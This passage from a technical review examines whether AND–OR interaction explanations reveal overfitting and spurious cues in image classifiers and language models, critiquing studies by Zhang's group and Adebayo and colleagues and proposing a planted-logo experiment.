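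The 0.00 is itself an average, so it can hide changes on individual prompts. Removing both groups raised that model's accuracy from 54.6% to 57.6%, because changes on different prompts cancelled in the average but did not affect the answers equally. These models were barely better than guessing between two labels, so it is hard to know whether the same balance would appear in a model that does the task well. Heads can also play different roles in different tasks. When Wang tested the same six cancellers on finding antonyms, removing them lowered the correct answer's score by 1.56, so they were helping on that task.

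In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found a closer parallel to the watermark. They studied GPT-2 small on sentences that name two people and repeat one of the names, where the model has to supply the other. They ran the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one without the repetition, then copied the activations of individual attention heads from one run to the other. For each head, they calculated the same kind of difference as for a pair of input features, treating the head as one feature and the rest of the network as the other.

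One head that copies the correct name raised the model's preference for that name by 2.575 when it was the only head with its normal activation. Corrupting only this head in a normal run lowered the preference by 0.294. The difference between these effects is an interaction of −2.281. The usual test changes one head in a normal run, and this head ranked twelfth out of 144 on that test, although it had the largest effect by itself.

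Negative interactions didn't reliably identify which parts were redundant, although redundancy is the natural explanation for them. Four "backup" heads also had negative interactions with the rest of the network, which would make sense if they duplicated the main name-copying heads. But removing the main heads hardly changed the contribution of three of them. Another backup head had an interaction close to zero with the rest of the network, yet its contribution rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed the main heads. They had to test particular groups together to find this out.

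Similar cancellation can happen in image classifiers. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) split a network's output among all the routes a signal can take from input to output. A route's contribution is the product of the slopes along it, summed as the input changes gradually from a baseline to the real image. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and examined a neuron that was strongly active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3".

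The neuron had 16,384 routes to that score through the next two layers, many of them strong. Their positive and negative contributions were about as large as in cases where the neuron had a clear overall effect, but here they almost exactly cancelled. This happened with black, grey, white and average-image baselines. The researchers chose this neuron partly because its activity had little relation to its contribution, so the result shows that such cancellation occurs in an image classifier but not how common it is. In ViT-B, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, they found positive and negative contributions from routes through pairs of attention heads. The balance between them varied and sometimes changed sign from one image to another of the same class, so an average over the class could again hide both the positive and the negative contributions.

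## Are cancelling interactions a sign of overfitting?

Cancelling interactions often grow stronger as a network overfits, but unstable outputs produce them too, so they are only weak evidence of overfitting. Quanshi Zhang's group makes the stronger claim that overfitting mainly adds medium- and high-order interactions, that most of their effects cancel, and that few of them carry over to new data. Zhang co-authored the papers behind all the experiments described below.

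An invented example shows why this could happen. Suppose a network has memorised one training image and outputs 5 when at least nine of the image's ten patches are visible, and 0 otherwise. With AND interactions alone, each of the ten sets of nine patches has an effect of 5. When all ten patches are visible, these effects add up to 50, so the full set must have an effect of −45 to bring the output to 5. The gross effect is 95 and the net effect is 5. A pattern that depends on nearly every detail of one image will therefore tend to have high-order interactions that cancel, but it is much less safe to infer memorisation from cancellation.

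### Two phases of training

In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tracked the interactions of several networks over 512 epochs, or passes through the training data. The networks were LeNet, AlexNet and VGG image classifiers, two small versions of BERT that classified film reviews, and DGCNN, which classifies 3D shapes. At different stages of training, the researchers summed the positive and negative salient effects separately at each order.

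Before training, most of the interaction strength was at medium orders. In the first phase, medium- and high-order interactions weakened and low-order ones strengthened. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions of gradually increasing order. During this phase, the gap between training loss and test loss widened (loss is the error score that training tries to reduce).

The timing matches partly by construction, because the researchers set the boundary between the phases at the epoch where the gap began to widen. A more informative finding is that most of the networks had only the lowest-order interactions just before that point. But test accuracy kept rising in the second phase, and the researchers accept that useful and overfitted features develop at the same time. A rise in high-order strength therefore doesn't show when further training starts to do harm.

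Ren and colleagues offer a theory of why networks learn low-order interactions first. They treat training as fitting the finished network's interactions while noise in the parameters gradually declines. In their equations, the noise works like a penalty on the square of each effect, and the penalty doubles with every additional feature. Early in training, the penalty suppresses nearly all but the low-order effects. As the noise declines, higher-order effects appear, until the network has its final set. A correct rule that needs six features would also appear late, so late appearance is not proof of overfitting.

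In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported the same two phases in a VGG-16 trained for 256 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They computed the interactions on 200 validation images, one from each class. The network had not trained on these images, so the high-order effects that appeared late in training can't come from memorising them. The network could be misapplying patterns it memorised from its training images, or its outputs could have become more erratic under masking.

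### Do high-order effects carry over to test images?

To measure whether interactions carry over from training to test images, the group compares their average effects on the two sets. For each order, it adds up the smaller of the two averages for every interaction and divides by the sum of the larger ones. The resulting similarity is 1 when the averages are identical. If two interactions have average effects of 2 and 1 on training images and 1 and 1 on test images, the similarity is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. The measure treats positive and negative effects as different, so an effect that changes sign between the two sets adds nothing to the numerator.

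Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to LeNet on handwritten digits and to VGG networks on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and a set of bird photographs, using the first ten classes of each dataset. Similarity kept falling as the order increased. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* found the same trend in two VGG networks, a ResNet-20 and BERT-Tiny.

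Some of this decline would occur even if all orders carried over equally well. Noise in an interaction grows with its order, so a real effect that would be obvious at order 1 could be very hard to detect at order 10. Averaging over many images reduces this noise, but higher orders remain noisier than lower ones.

The measure also identifies a set of features by its index, which for images apparently means the positions of the patches. If a bird's beak is in different patches in two photographs, the network can use the beak in both without the same interaction appearing twice. This would probably affect combinations of many patches most, because every patch has to show the same part of the bird in both photographs.

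In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues deliberately caused overfitting by giving wrong labels to 0.17% of the training images, about 100 of the 60,000 for MNIST. They trained VGG networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the networks used interactions of much higher order for the mislabelled images than for the correctly labelled ones. This is stronger evidence than the similarity curves, because a network can hardly fit a digit 7 with the label "3" without memorising something about that image. The experiment shows that memorisation can produce high-order interactions, but it doesn't measure how many of the high-order interactions in an ordinary network come from memorisation.

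### One network for each half of the data

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN*, also describe two earlier experiments as insufficiently rigorous. One showed that networks trained with wrong labels have more high-order interactions, and the other showed that these high-order interactions are less robust to noise in the input. To judge each interaction separately, they trained a second network on the test data and checked whether it had the same interaction.

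The August 2026 paper uses this method in its most detailed test. Zhang and colleagues split the Tiny-ImageNet training set into two equal halves with no images in common and trained a VGG-16 on each. They treated the second half as the test data. A salient interaction in the first network counted as generalizable if the second network also had it as a salient interaction with the same sign. After 256 epochs, the generalizable share of the effects was:

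| Effects in the first network | Generalizable share |
|---|---|
| Order 1 | over 70% |
| Order 6 | 32.75% |
| All positive effects | 42.7% |
| All negative effects | 31.6% |

After only eight epochs, most of the strength was at orders 1 and 2, and these effects already carried over well.

The last two percentages do imply that the effects that don't generalize cancel more. Suppose the positive effects add up to 60 and the negative ones to −40. The generalizable effects would then be about +26 and −13, leaving a net effect of 13, or 34% of their gross strength. The remaining effects would be about +34 and −27, leaving a net effect of 7, or 11% of their gross strength.

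But a negative sign is weak evidence about whether a particular interaction will carry over. In this example, 68% of the negative strength fails to carry over, compared with 62% of all the strength.

It is also unclear why the two networks differ. They were trained on different images, but they presumably also started from different random weights, which alone could change many interactions. When Li and Zhang compared networks trained for the same task, between 5% and 50% of one network's salient interactions were missing from the other. A useful control would be to train two networks on the *same* half from different starting weights. If they also shared only a third of the effects at order 6, overfitting would explain little of the low figure.

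The percentages for different orders are hard to compare without a baseline for chance. Ten features give 20 possible effects at order 1, counting AND and OR, and 420 at order 6. If half of the order-1 effects and 5% of the order-6 effects are salient in the second network, chance agreement will be much more common at order 1. The 32.75% at order 6 could then be far above chance, which would suggest that many sixth-order interactions are real.

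Interactions that pass the test aren't necessarily good either. Both halves come from the same collection, so a cue that works equally well on test data would pass. If the test used the joint fitting procedure that Chen and colleagues introduced, that could also have increased the agreement.

### Confusing samples

*Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* reports that the high-order, cancelling interactions of the overfitting phase appear on only some training images, which it calls confusing samples. The interactions of the other images change little.

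The images with many cancelling interactions overlap with the images that are hard for the network, but the two groups are not the same. The paper compared them using a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-20 on MNIST, defining hard images as those with the highest loss, averaged over training. Most hard images had many cancelling interactions, while easy ones usually had only low-order interactions. But some hard images had very few interactions of any kind, which left little evidence for a confident classification. And as mentioned earlier, the network classified some confusing samples with high confidence. Looking for high loss would therefore miss some images with many cancelling interactions and include some without them.

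The paper then tests whether different networks find the same images confusing. It compares the average order of each image's interactions, weighted by their strength. It leaves out cancellation because it rarely found high-order interactions that did not cancel. Two ResNets trained on the same CIFAR-10 data from different initial weights disagreed about most of the images. Networks with the same weights in their early layers agreed much more closely, even when trained on different images. In one test with two separate sets of 1,000 training images, sharing only the first layer was enough.

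So random differences in the early layers had more influence than the choice of training images. This weakens the claim that these interactions come from overfitting, since an overfitted pattern should depend on the examples the network was trained on. It also strengthens the worry about the two-halves test, where the images differed and the starting weights probably did too.

The comparison may exaggerate the importance of the early layers. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues masked features after the first layer of most of their non-VGG image networks. If the 2025 paper did the same with its ResNets, networks with the same first layer would receive identical masked feature maps for a given photograph, but networks with different first layers would not. Some of the disagreement between networks with different first layers could then come from the masking.

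### Decay and spindle shapes

Cheng and colleagues look at how interaction strength is spread across orders rather than judging individual interactions. They propose that generalizable interactions have a decay shape, strongest at order 1 and weaker at each higher order, while non-generalizable ones have a spindle shape, with most of their strength at medium orders and little at either end.

AlexNet, BERT-Medium and two VGG networks were trained until the loss gap widened, then trained further into the overfitting phase. The interactions had a decay shape by the end of the first phase. The changes during overfitting had a spindle shape.

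In two further experiments, Cheng and colleagues either added random noise to the parameters of well-trained image classifiers or altered the input with an adversarial perturbation, a small change calculated to disturb the output. Both produced new interactions in a spindle shape, which grew as the noise or perturbation got stronger. They regard this as support for their theory because they expect such changes to create non-generalizable patterns.

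But neither change involves further training, and the adversarial perturbation doesn't alter the network at all. If a spindle can appear without the network learning anything, finding one late in training is not enough to show that the network has learned an overfitted pattern. The earlier noise calculation gave a similar shape, with a peak at order 6, from random errors in the outputs alone.

The main reason is again that the medium orders contain the most sets, so almost any disturbance that slightly affects all the interactions will look strongest there. Variation between fits could also contribute, since Chen and colleagues got very different lists for the same sentence and network.

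Cheng and colleagues also divide a network's total strength at each order into a decay part and a spindle part, by fitting four numbers so that the two curves together match the measured totals. When they added noise, the spindle part grew while the decay part stayed fairly stable. The split could therefore help measure how much disturbance a network contains, but it can't sort individual interactions by whether they generalise. Cheng and colleagues warn that some interactions in the decay part may fail to generalise and some in the spindle part may generalise.

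### Three phases, and what happens when the extra effects go

He and colleagues split the later part of training in two, based on the share of effects that carry over to the second network. Their first phase is the familiar one, in which noise disappears and simple interactions develop. In the second, the network adds both simple and complex interactions, but the newer ones carry over less well, and test loss falls more slowly than training loss. In the third, nearly all the new interactions are high-order ones that don't carry over, and test loss levels off or rises. This description fits the continued improvement in test accuracy better than a single overfitting phase does.

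To test whether these interactions cause overfitting, He and colleagues subtracted the effects of the non-shared interactions from the outputs of VGG and ResNet image classifiers and several language models that classified film reviews, then recalculated the loss. The gap between training and test loss narrowed considerably, mostly because the training loss rose; the test loss hardly changed.

This result links the non-shared interactions to the training images more directly than the other experiments do. But if their effects had cancelled completely on an unmasked image, subtracting them would have left the output and the loss unchanged. The change in training loss must therefore come from the part that did not cancel. Cancellation may accompany overfitting, but effects that cancel completely can't produce a gap between training and test loss.

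The design also makes some increase in training loss likely. The second network never saw the first network's training images, so keeping only the effects that both networks share makes the first network behave more like one that has not seen them. A useful control would be to remove equally strong effects chosen at random from the same orders and see whether the gap narrows as much.

The choice of second network also matters. He et al. tried several and counted an interaction as generalizable if any of them had it. Under this rule, adding networks can raise the generalizable share but never lower it. They say it is an open question whether an interaction that appears in just one of the networks should count. Their preprint is also unfinished. Some of its references to appendices are placeholders, and they say they did not test models with more than a billion parameters, although they list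 Llama3.1-8B among the models tested.

### Evidence from pruning

If cancelling interactions are harmful overfitted patterns, removing them should improve a network's performance on new images. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) offers some evidence. It removed parameters in steps from two networks trained on CIFAR-10, up to 50.2% of the parameters in a ResNet-56 and 99.2% in a VGG-19, and checked after each step which interactions were still present with the same sign.

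Light pruning mainly removed interactions of order 4 and above and barely changed accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply once pruning began to remove interactions of orders 1 to 3. About half of the removed high-order interactions had positive effects and half had negative effects, and their distribution was spindle-shaped.

The paper concludes that high-order interactions act like noise. That seems reasonable, but this noise may be harmless. The positive and negative effects roughly cancel on a complete image, so losing both barely changes the answer. If they were doing serious damage, accuracy would probably rise when they disappeared. They could still matter when part of the image is missing, as with the watermark on the dog.

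### Interactions that only one language model has

Lou and colleagues make a similar argument about language models. They compared models from the Qwen, LLaMA, Falcon and Phi families, among others, on financial texts and WikiText, a general text collection. For each group of interactions, they divided the absolute net effect by the gross effect, so that 0 means complete cancellation and 1 means none. Interactions shared between models were mostly of lower order and cancelled less than those found in only one model, which tended to be of higher order.

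The paper describes the non-shared interactions as overfitted or noise-like, but if two models were trained on different documents, a phrase that helps only one of them could be sound knowledge. Even a non-shared interaction that is noise may be harmless if its effect cancels out.

The rule that a shared interaction must have the same sign in both models could also explain part of the difference in cancellation. Evidence that pushes both models towards the predicted word easily meets this rule. Unrelated errors in the two models will often have opposite signs, so they end up in the non-shared group, where they cancel.

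### Separating overfitting from instability

Retraining should help distinguish an overfitted pattern from an unstable output. If a network has learned to rely on a scratch in three X-rays, the scratch should often matter again when we retrain the network on the same data from new starting weights. It should stop mattering if we leave out those three X-rays. An interaction that comes from instability should change in both cases.

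| Source of the interaction | Same data, new starting weights | Relevant examples left out |
|---|---|---|
| Regular pattern in the data | Usually remains | Usually remains |
| Overfitted pattern | Often remains | Disappears |
| Unstable output | Changes | Changes |

The differences won't always be this clear, because networks with different starting weights can memorise different examples, so several networks of each kind would be necessary. The mislabelled images would be a good start, since the experimenters know which examples to leave out. The two-halves test can't separate the last two rows, because it presumably changes the data and the starting weights together, so neither kind of interaction would carry over.

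The experiments also cover a narrow range of networks and inputs. Most of the image results come from older classifiers such as VGG, AlexNet and ResNet, trained on small images. In the studies that used only ten of 64 blocks, an interaction of order 6 covers less than a tenth of the feature map. Whether an interaction counts as simple or complex therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter divides the image.

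### Why the "interaction bottleneck" is a different finding

A December 2025 paper on an "interaction bottleneck" appears to contradict all of this. It finds that networks are weakest at middle orders, where the spindle peaks. Ren and colleagues mention an earlier result that found the same weakness.

The two findings use the word "order" differently. The bottleneck concerns pairs of features, and its order is the number of *other* features visible when we measure the pair. We average the measurement over all contexts of the same size, so positive and negative values can cancel. In the watermarked dog example, the ear and the snout have an interaction of 2 when the watermark is masked and 0 when it is visible. On the bottleneck measure, the pair therefore has no interaction at the higher order, although the AND interaction of all three features is −2.

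Random noise in the outputs would give a peak at medium orders when we add up absolute AND effects, but a dip at medium orders on the bottleneck measure, which averages over contexts. With ten features, a pair has one context in which the other eight are all masked, 70 in which four of them are visible, and one in which all eight are visible. If every output has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the noise in the pair's average is 2σ when none or all of the other eight are visible, but only about 0.24σ when four are, because that average covers 70 contexts.

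## Can interactions expose a spurious cue in a model that tests well?

Interactions can in principle expose a spurious cue if the cue is among the chosen features, but checking them for signs of overfitting won't reveal it. If every dog photograph in a collection has the same watermark, two networks trained on separate halves of the collection can both learn a positive, first-order interaction for the watermark, and that interaction would pass the two-halves test as generalizable. This is an inference from the design of the test, not an experimental result.

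The test could catch the watermark if the second network learned from photographs without watermarks. But the two networks would also reflect any other differences between their training photographs, such as the breeds shown. Anyone with watermark-free photographs could simply check the first network's accuracy on them, although this wouldn't reveal which feature caused any errors.

A person therefore has to judge which interactions make sense. The most direct evidence that this can reveal correct answers reached for the wrong reasons comes from language models.

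### Legal verdicts that depend on the wrong phrases

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, studied four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two of them trained on legal texts. This is another paper from Quanshi Zhang's group. For each task, they took 100 random cases, and two senior legal experts chose ten phrases from each case. A group of 16 experts and volunteers then sorted the phrases by majority vote:

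- *Relevant* phrases give the direct reason for the verdict.
- *Irrelevant* phrases, such as the time of day, do not.
- *Forbidden* phrases are misleading, usually because they describe what somebody else did.

These labels determine which effects count as reliable. An AND effect is reliable if its set contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The method divides an OR effect equally among its phrases and counts the relevant phrases' shares as reliable. The final score is the reliable fraction of the gross strength of all salient interactions.

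In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, injuring him slightly. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie dies. SaulLM-7B, a model trained on English legal texts, correctly answered "assault" for Andy. The phrases "slightly injured" and "bit" had effects of 0.47 and 0.33, but three phrases about Bob's attack also had effects: −1.04 for "death", 0.93 for "with a shovel" and 0.19 for "injuring". Only 41.5% of the interaction strength was reliable. For BAI-Law-13B, a Chinese legal model that read the original version of the case, the reliable share was 44.5%.

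The three effects from Bob's attack add up to only 0.08, although their gross strength is 2.16. Someone who saw only this sum would think the attack hardly affected the verdict on Andy. Other interactions also contain these phrases, so their full influence may be different. This is a rare case in which effects in a trained model cancel out and hide something that people had independently labelled as improper.

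Chen and colleagues report that over half of the interactions were unreliable across the models, though their score measures the strength of interactions, not their number. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), includes individual cases in which 30% to 87% of the strength was reliable. It also reports that when the researchers added up all the AND effects and all the OR effects separately, between 63% and 98% of the strength cancelled in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and 30% cancelled in the other.

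### A changed occupation and a changed verdict

In another case, two men with a knife rob Andy on his way home. SaulLM-7B answered "robbery" when the text called Andy a judge, and the phrase "a judge" alone had an effect of 0.19. When Chen and colleagues changed "a judge" to "a volunteer", the answer became "not mentioned". The model still answered "robbery" for a lawyer or a policeman, but not for a programmer.

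This is stronger evidence than the assault case because the researchers changed one realistic text into another and the model's answer changed. That confirms, without relying on interactions, that the occupation matters. Yet 81% to 84% of the interaction strength was reliable for both the judge and the volunteer, about twice as much as in the assault case, so a model can score high on reliability and still have an obvious fault.

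The scoring rule is partly responsible. One interaction combined the occupation with "a day's work" and "belongings", and changing the occupation from judge to volunteer reduced its effect from 0.22 to 0.06. The interaction still counted as reliable because "belongings" is a relevant phrase and none of the three is forbidden. A spurious cue combined with a relevant phrase can therefore count as reliable unless someone has labelled the cue forbidden.

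The watermarked dog shows how much the score depends on such choices. Suppose the ear and the snout are relevant. With only AND interactions, 75% of the strength is reliable if we label the watermark irrelevant, and 50% if we label it forbidden. With only OR interactions, 67% is reliable under either label. The sparsity penalty is the same for both sets of interactions, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these scores.

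The number of phrases with each label also affects the score. The assault case had four relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden phrases, so only 60 of the 1,023 possible AND sets could count as reliable. The robbery case had three relevant phrases, seven irrelevant ones and no forbidden ones, so 896 could. The difference is smaller for low-order interactions, which the models mostly used. Among pairs, 31% could be reliable in the assault case and 53% in the robbery case. Shuffling the labels among the phrases and recalculating the score would show what a model would get by chance.

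### How far the legal results go

The experimenters did not train the models to rely on any particular phrase, so there is no known right answer to compare the interactions with. For some cases they added emotional words or occupations to the text, which tests how an existing model responds to those words but not whether the method finds a known dependence.

The ten phrases in the assault case also excluded the names "Andy" and "Bob", so the names were always visible. If the model connected "hit" with Bob, the joint effect would appear as an effect of "hit" alone. The interactions suggest that Bob's actions affected the verdict on Andy, but they can't show how well the model kept track of who did what.

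The 16 annotators mostly agreed, partly because the researchers had chosen simple cases. The labels still involve legal judgement. Fifteen annotators marked "death" as forbidden, but a court might hold Andy partly responsible for the death if he and Bob had planned the attack together.

A score based on salient interactions can also leave out most of the gross strength. In a third case, from *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, the 50 strongest interactions had an average strength of 0.078, and the other 1,998 averaged 0.005. The strong ones therefore add up to 3.9 and the weak ones to about 10, though many of the weak ones may be noise.

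Chen and colleagues also argue that the preference for low-order interactions challenges the assumption that language models can reason in long chains. This doesn't follow from the experiment, at least for the individual cases, because the prompt asked for the charge in one word, so the models couldn't write out any steps.

### Evidence from image classifiers

No one seems to have published a test in which they plant a cue in an image classifier and check whether AND–OR interactions reveal it. The eyeglasses experiment by Zhang and colleagues had some of what such a test needs, because its nine face parts included the hair and the chin, which should have little to do with whether someone is wearing glasses. But the experiment measured how often interactions recurred across faces, and a network that relied on hair could have done well on this measure if people with glasses in the dataset tended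 to have a certain hairstyle.

The closest vision study, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), explains an image classifier through circuits rather than interactions. Circuits are groups of connected features inside the network. The researchers chose seven ImageNet classes with spurious cues reported in earlier work, such as graffiti. For each class, they examined the top three circuits for one image containing the cue and report that the circuits consistently included it. Switching off the feature for the cue made the network less dependent on the cue and barely reduced overall accuracy.

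Switching off the feature gives useful evidence that the network used it. However, the researchers knew which cue they were looking for and chose images that contained it. One image per class is too few to estimate how often an unsuspecting user would notice the cue. The study's features are also internal to the network, so its success doesn't show that interactions between image patches would expose a cue.

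### When the cue is not among the features

If a cue c is in one of the fifteen blocks that the ten-block procedure never masks, each AND interaction changes to

I′(A) = I(A) + I(A ∪ {c})

where I is the interaction we would get if c were one of the features. For the empty set, this gives v(∅) + I({c}). The cue's own effect therefore becomes part of the constant, and its joint effects become part of other interactions. This is why the ear and the snout lost their interaction in the earlier dog example, where the constant also rose from 0 to 2.

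If the constant (the log odds of "dog" with all ten blocks masked) is high, something in the rest of the image supports that answer. It could be a watermark, but it could also be the dog's legs. A simple improvement would be to treat the other fifteen blocks as an eleventh feature, which would double the number of runs to 2,048. If this feature had strong effects, the experimenter could divide it into smaller parts.

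Even if a cue lies in one of the ten blocks, masking that block may not remove it. Each position in a feature map depends on an area of the image, and these areas overlap. In the ResNet-18 layer that Zhang and colleagues mask, each position depends on 43 × 43 pixels, while a block corresponds to about 40 × 40. Masking the block that contains a small logo can therefore leave traces of the logo in neighbouring blocks, so the logo's effect may look weaker or seem to come from those blocks. The problem is smaller in VGG-16, where each position depends on 14 × 14 pixels and a block corresponds to about 44 × 44. Masking the pixels directly would avoid this overlap but create artificial edges in the image.

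Some cues are spread over the whole image. Suppose one hospital's X-rays are slightly blurred, or one camera gives every photograph a yellow tint. The blur or tint is in all 25 blocks, so it is still visible after the experimenter masks ten of them. If the network can recognise the cue from the remaining fifteen, the cue's effect will be mostly in the constant. If the network responds to the cue only in combination with the object, the effect will appear in interactions between the blocks that show the object. To isolate the effect of a tint, the experimenter would have to suspect it already and define a feature for it, which could be switched off by correcting the colour of the whole image.

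### Someone still has to recognise the problem

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes detection methods that only show experts what a model relies on and let them decide whether it is spurious. Interactions would have to be used this way too, since they don't show on their own whether a cue is spurious.

Judging interactions is also a lot of work. *SPEX* (2025), which extracts interactions from language models, lists slow manual inspection among its limitations and calls for better visualisations. If an image classifier had 50 salient interactions per photograph, an inspector would have to read 5,000 for 100 photographs. The legal study takes a sensible shortcut by labelling the ten features and using a rule to sort the interactions. Labelling is harder for images, because a block may contain part of a dog, some grass and a faint watermark that the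 annotator doesn't notice.

An inspector would also need to find the same cue in many photographs, even when it appears in different blocks. *ExSum* (2022) observes that when people say a model relies on a watermark, they usually mean that it does so for any image containing the watermark.

### An experiment that would test the method

Researchers have already used planted cues to test other explanations, as in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). A similar experiment for AND–OR interactions could train three groups of networks to distinguish dogs from cats, with several networks in each group:

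| Small logo in the training images | What the networks can learn |
|---|---|
| On 95% of dogs and 5% of cats | The logo predicts "dog" |
| On half of the dogs and half of the cats | The logo is common but predicts nothing |
| On no images | Nothing about the logo |

The second and third groups are the clean-model controls. The third would show how an ordinary network reacts to an unfamiliar logo, which might cover part of the animal or just look odd. The second would show whether familiarity with the logo makes a difference. The experiment would then have five steps:

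1. Add the logo to test images and remove it again, to confirm that the first group relies on it and the controls don't. The first group should also score well on test images with the same 95% and 5% split.
2. Calculate the interactions for the same marked images in all three groups, with the blocks, baseline and threshold fixed in advance. Record how often the procedure selects the logo's block at all.
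3. Compare the gross strength of the interactions that include this block, and repeat the comparison on the same images without the logo.
4. Give the interactions to people who don't know about the logo or which networks are clean, and ask them to name anything suspicious.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with heatmaps and with a simple test that masks one block at a time.

Without the controls, it would be easy to mistake chance for success. If a clean network has 50 salient interactions with an average order of 3, each of the ten blocks will appear in about 15 of them on average, and noise in the outputs can add more. Finding the logo's block somewhere on the list would therefore be very weak evidence that the network relies on the logo. For the test to succeed, the block would have to be much more prominent in the first group than in the controls, and people would have to raise few false alarms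 about the clean networks.

The experiment should also include faint logos, logos that straddle two blocks, and a tint over the whole image. These would show how much the choice of features matters.

A harder version could test whether interactions reveal a cue whose effects cancel out. The experimenters could train a network so that the logo means "dog" next to a square and "cat" next to a circle, then test it on images with all three marks. If the network learned both rules about equally well, masking the logo alone might change little, and the logo's Shapley value might be close to zero, but its interactions with each of the other marks should still be strong. If simple masking or a heatmap finds the logo as often as interactions do, there would be little reason to run the network 1,024 times per image to compute them.

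## Do explanations reveal a cue that the user does not already suspect?

Users can often use explanations to confirm that an image classifier relies on a visible cue they already suspect, but they have had much less success discovering one they didn't suspect. The evidence covers heatmaps and several other kinds of explanation, but not AND–OR interactions.

### How a planted-cue test works

As in the logo experiment proposed above, the experimenter adds an artefact, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class, then trains one model on this data and a control model on clean data. If the first model relies on the tag, adding the tag to images of other classes should make it predict the tagged class. The experimenter then compares explanations for both models on images with and without the tag.

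| | Images with the tag | Images without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag | Pointing to the tag is a hit, and overlooking it is a miss | There is no tag to point to, so a user could only notice that something else looks odd |
| Clean model | Pointing to the tag is a false alarm | Ordinary explanations, for comparison |

Misses and false alarms need separate rates, because a method that highlighted every tag would never miss one but would also make every clean model look suspect. Suppose users reject 80% of faulty models and 60% of clean ones, and one model in ten is faulty. Out of 100 models, they would reject 8 faulty and 54 clean, so about 13% of their rejections would be correct.

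The test also has to distinguish confirming a suspected cue from discovering an unsuspected one. An engineer who suspects the tag can choose tagged images, ask for an explanation of the class that the tag favours, and look at the corner where the tag is. Without that suspicion, the engineer may never look at a tagged image, or may mistake a bright spot in the corner for noise.

### Confirming a tag and discovering one

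*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Julius Adebayo and three colleagues, covers both situations. The researchers trained models to judge a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and tell ten dog breeds apart. They planted one of three artefacts in a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

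They called a model spurious if adding the artefact moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the favoured class. A clean model had to stay below 10% for every class and all three artefacts. They trained five models of each kind from different random seeds.

For heatmaps, they tested four methods based on gradients, which measure how much the output would change with a small change to each pixel. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the artefact, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. They describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover the four methods:

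| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Clean model on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Spurious model against clean model, on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Spurious model on blurred images, against the ideal map for blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |

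The first row shows that the heatmaps highlighted a tag when the model relied on it. The last row shows that they failed for blur, even though the experimenters knew exactly where it was.

The second row is more worrying because the clean models' heatmaps also highlighted the tag. For dogs, the clean models' plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 with the ideal map, compared with 0.71 for the spurious models. A user who saw the tag highlighted on such a map would learn almost nothing about whether the model relied on it.

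Adebayo and colleagues use the third row to represent a user who doesn't know the cue and has only untagged images. They conclude that the maps would not alert this user. But for three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak on their scale, so the maps of spurious and clean models did differ. To interpret that difference, we would need to know how similar the maps are for two *clean* models that differ only in random seed. In any case, a user with only one model can't compare its maps with those of a clean model.

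They also tested TCAV, a concept activation method. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as a wrist, and TCAV measures how the score for a class responds when the network's internal activations move towards that concept. When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV revealed that the spurious models relied on them. It did not reveal reliance on blur, even when they supplied it as a concept. When they supplied only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between spurious and clean models.

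TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it only tests concepts that somebody thinks of. The researchers tried to get around this by automatically cutting images into segments and using those as concepts. The tag was a separate segment in only 25% of the images they tried, and the approach didn't work for stripes or blur.

The third kind of explanation, training-point ranking, lists the training images that most influenced the model's output for a given test image. When the test image had a tag and the model relied on tags, more of the top-ranked training images had tags too. A user could spot this, but only by choosing a tagged test image and noticing what the top-ranked images had in common. A standard quality measure, the number of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image, was misleading because it improved in the spurious models.

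### What 200 users decided

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and gave the other group no warning. These are the median ratings:

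| What participants saw | No warning, clean model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, clean model | Warning, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | **2** |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

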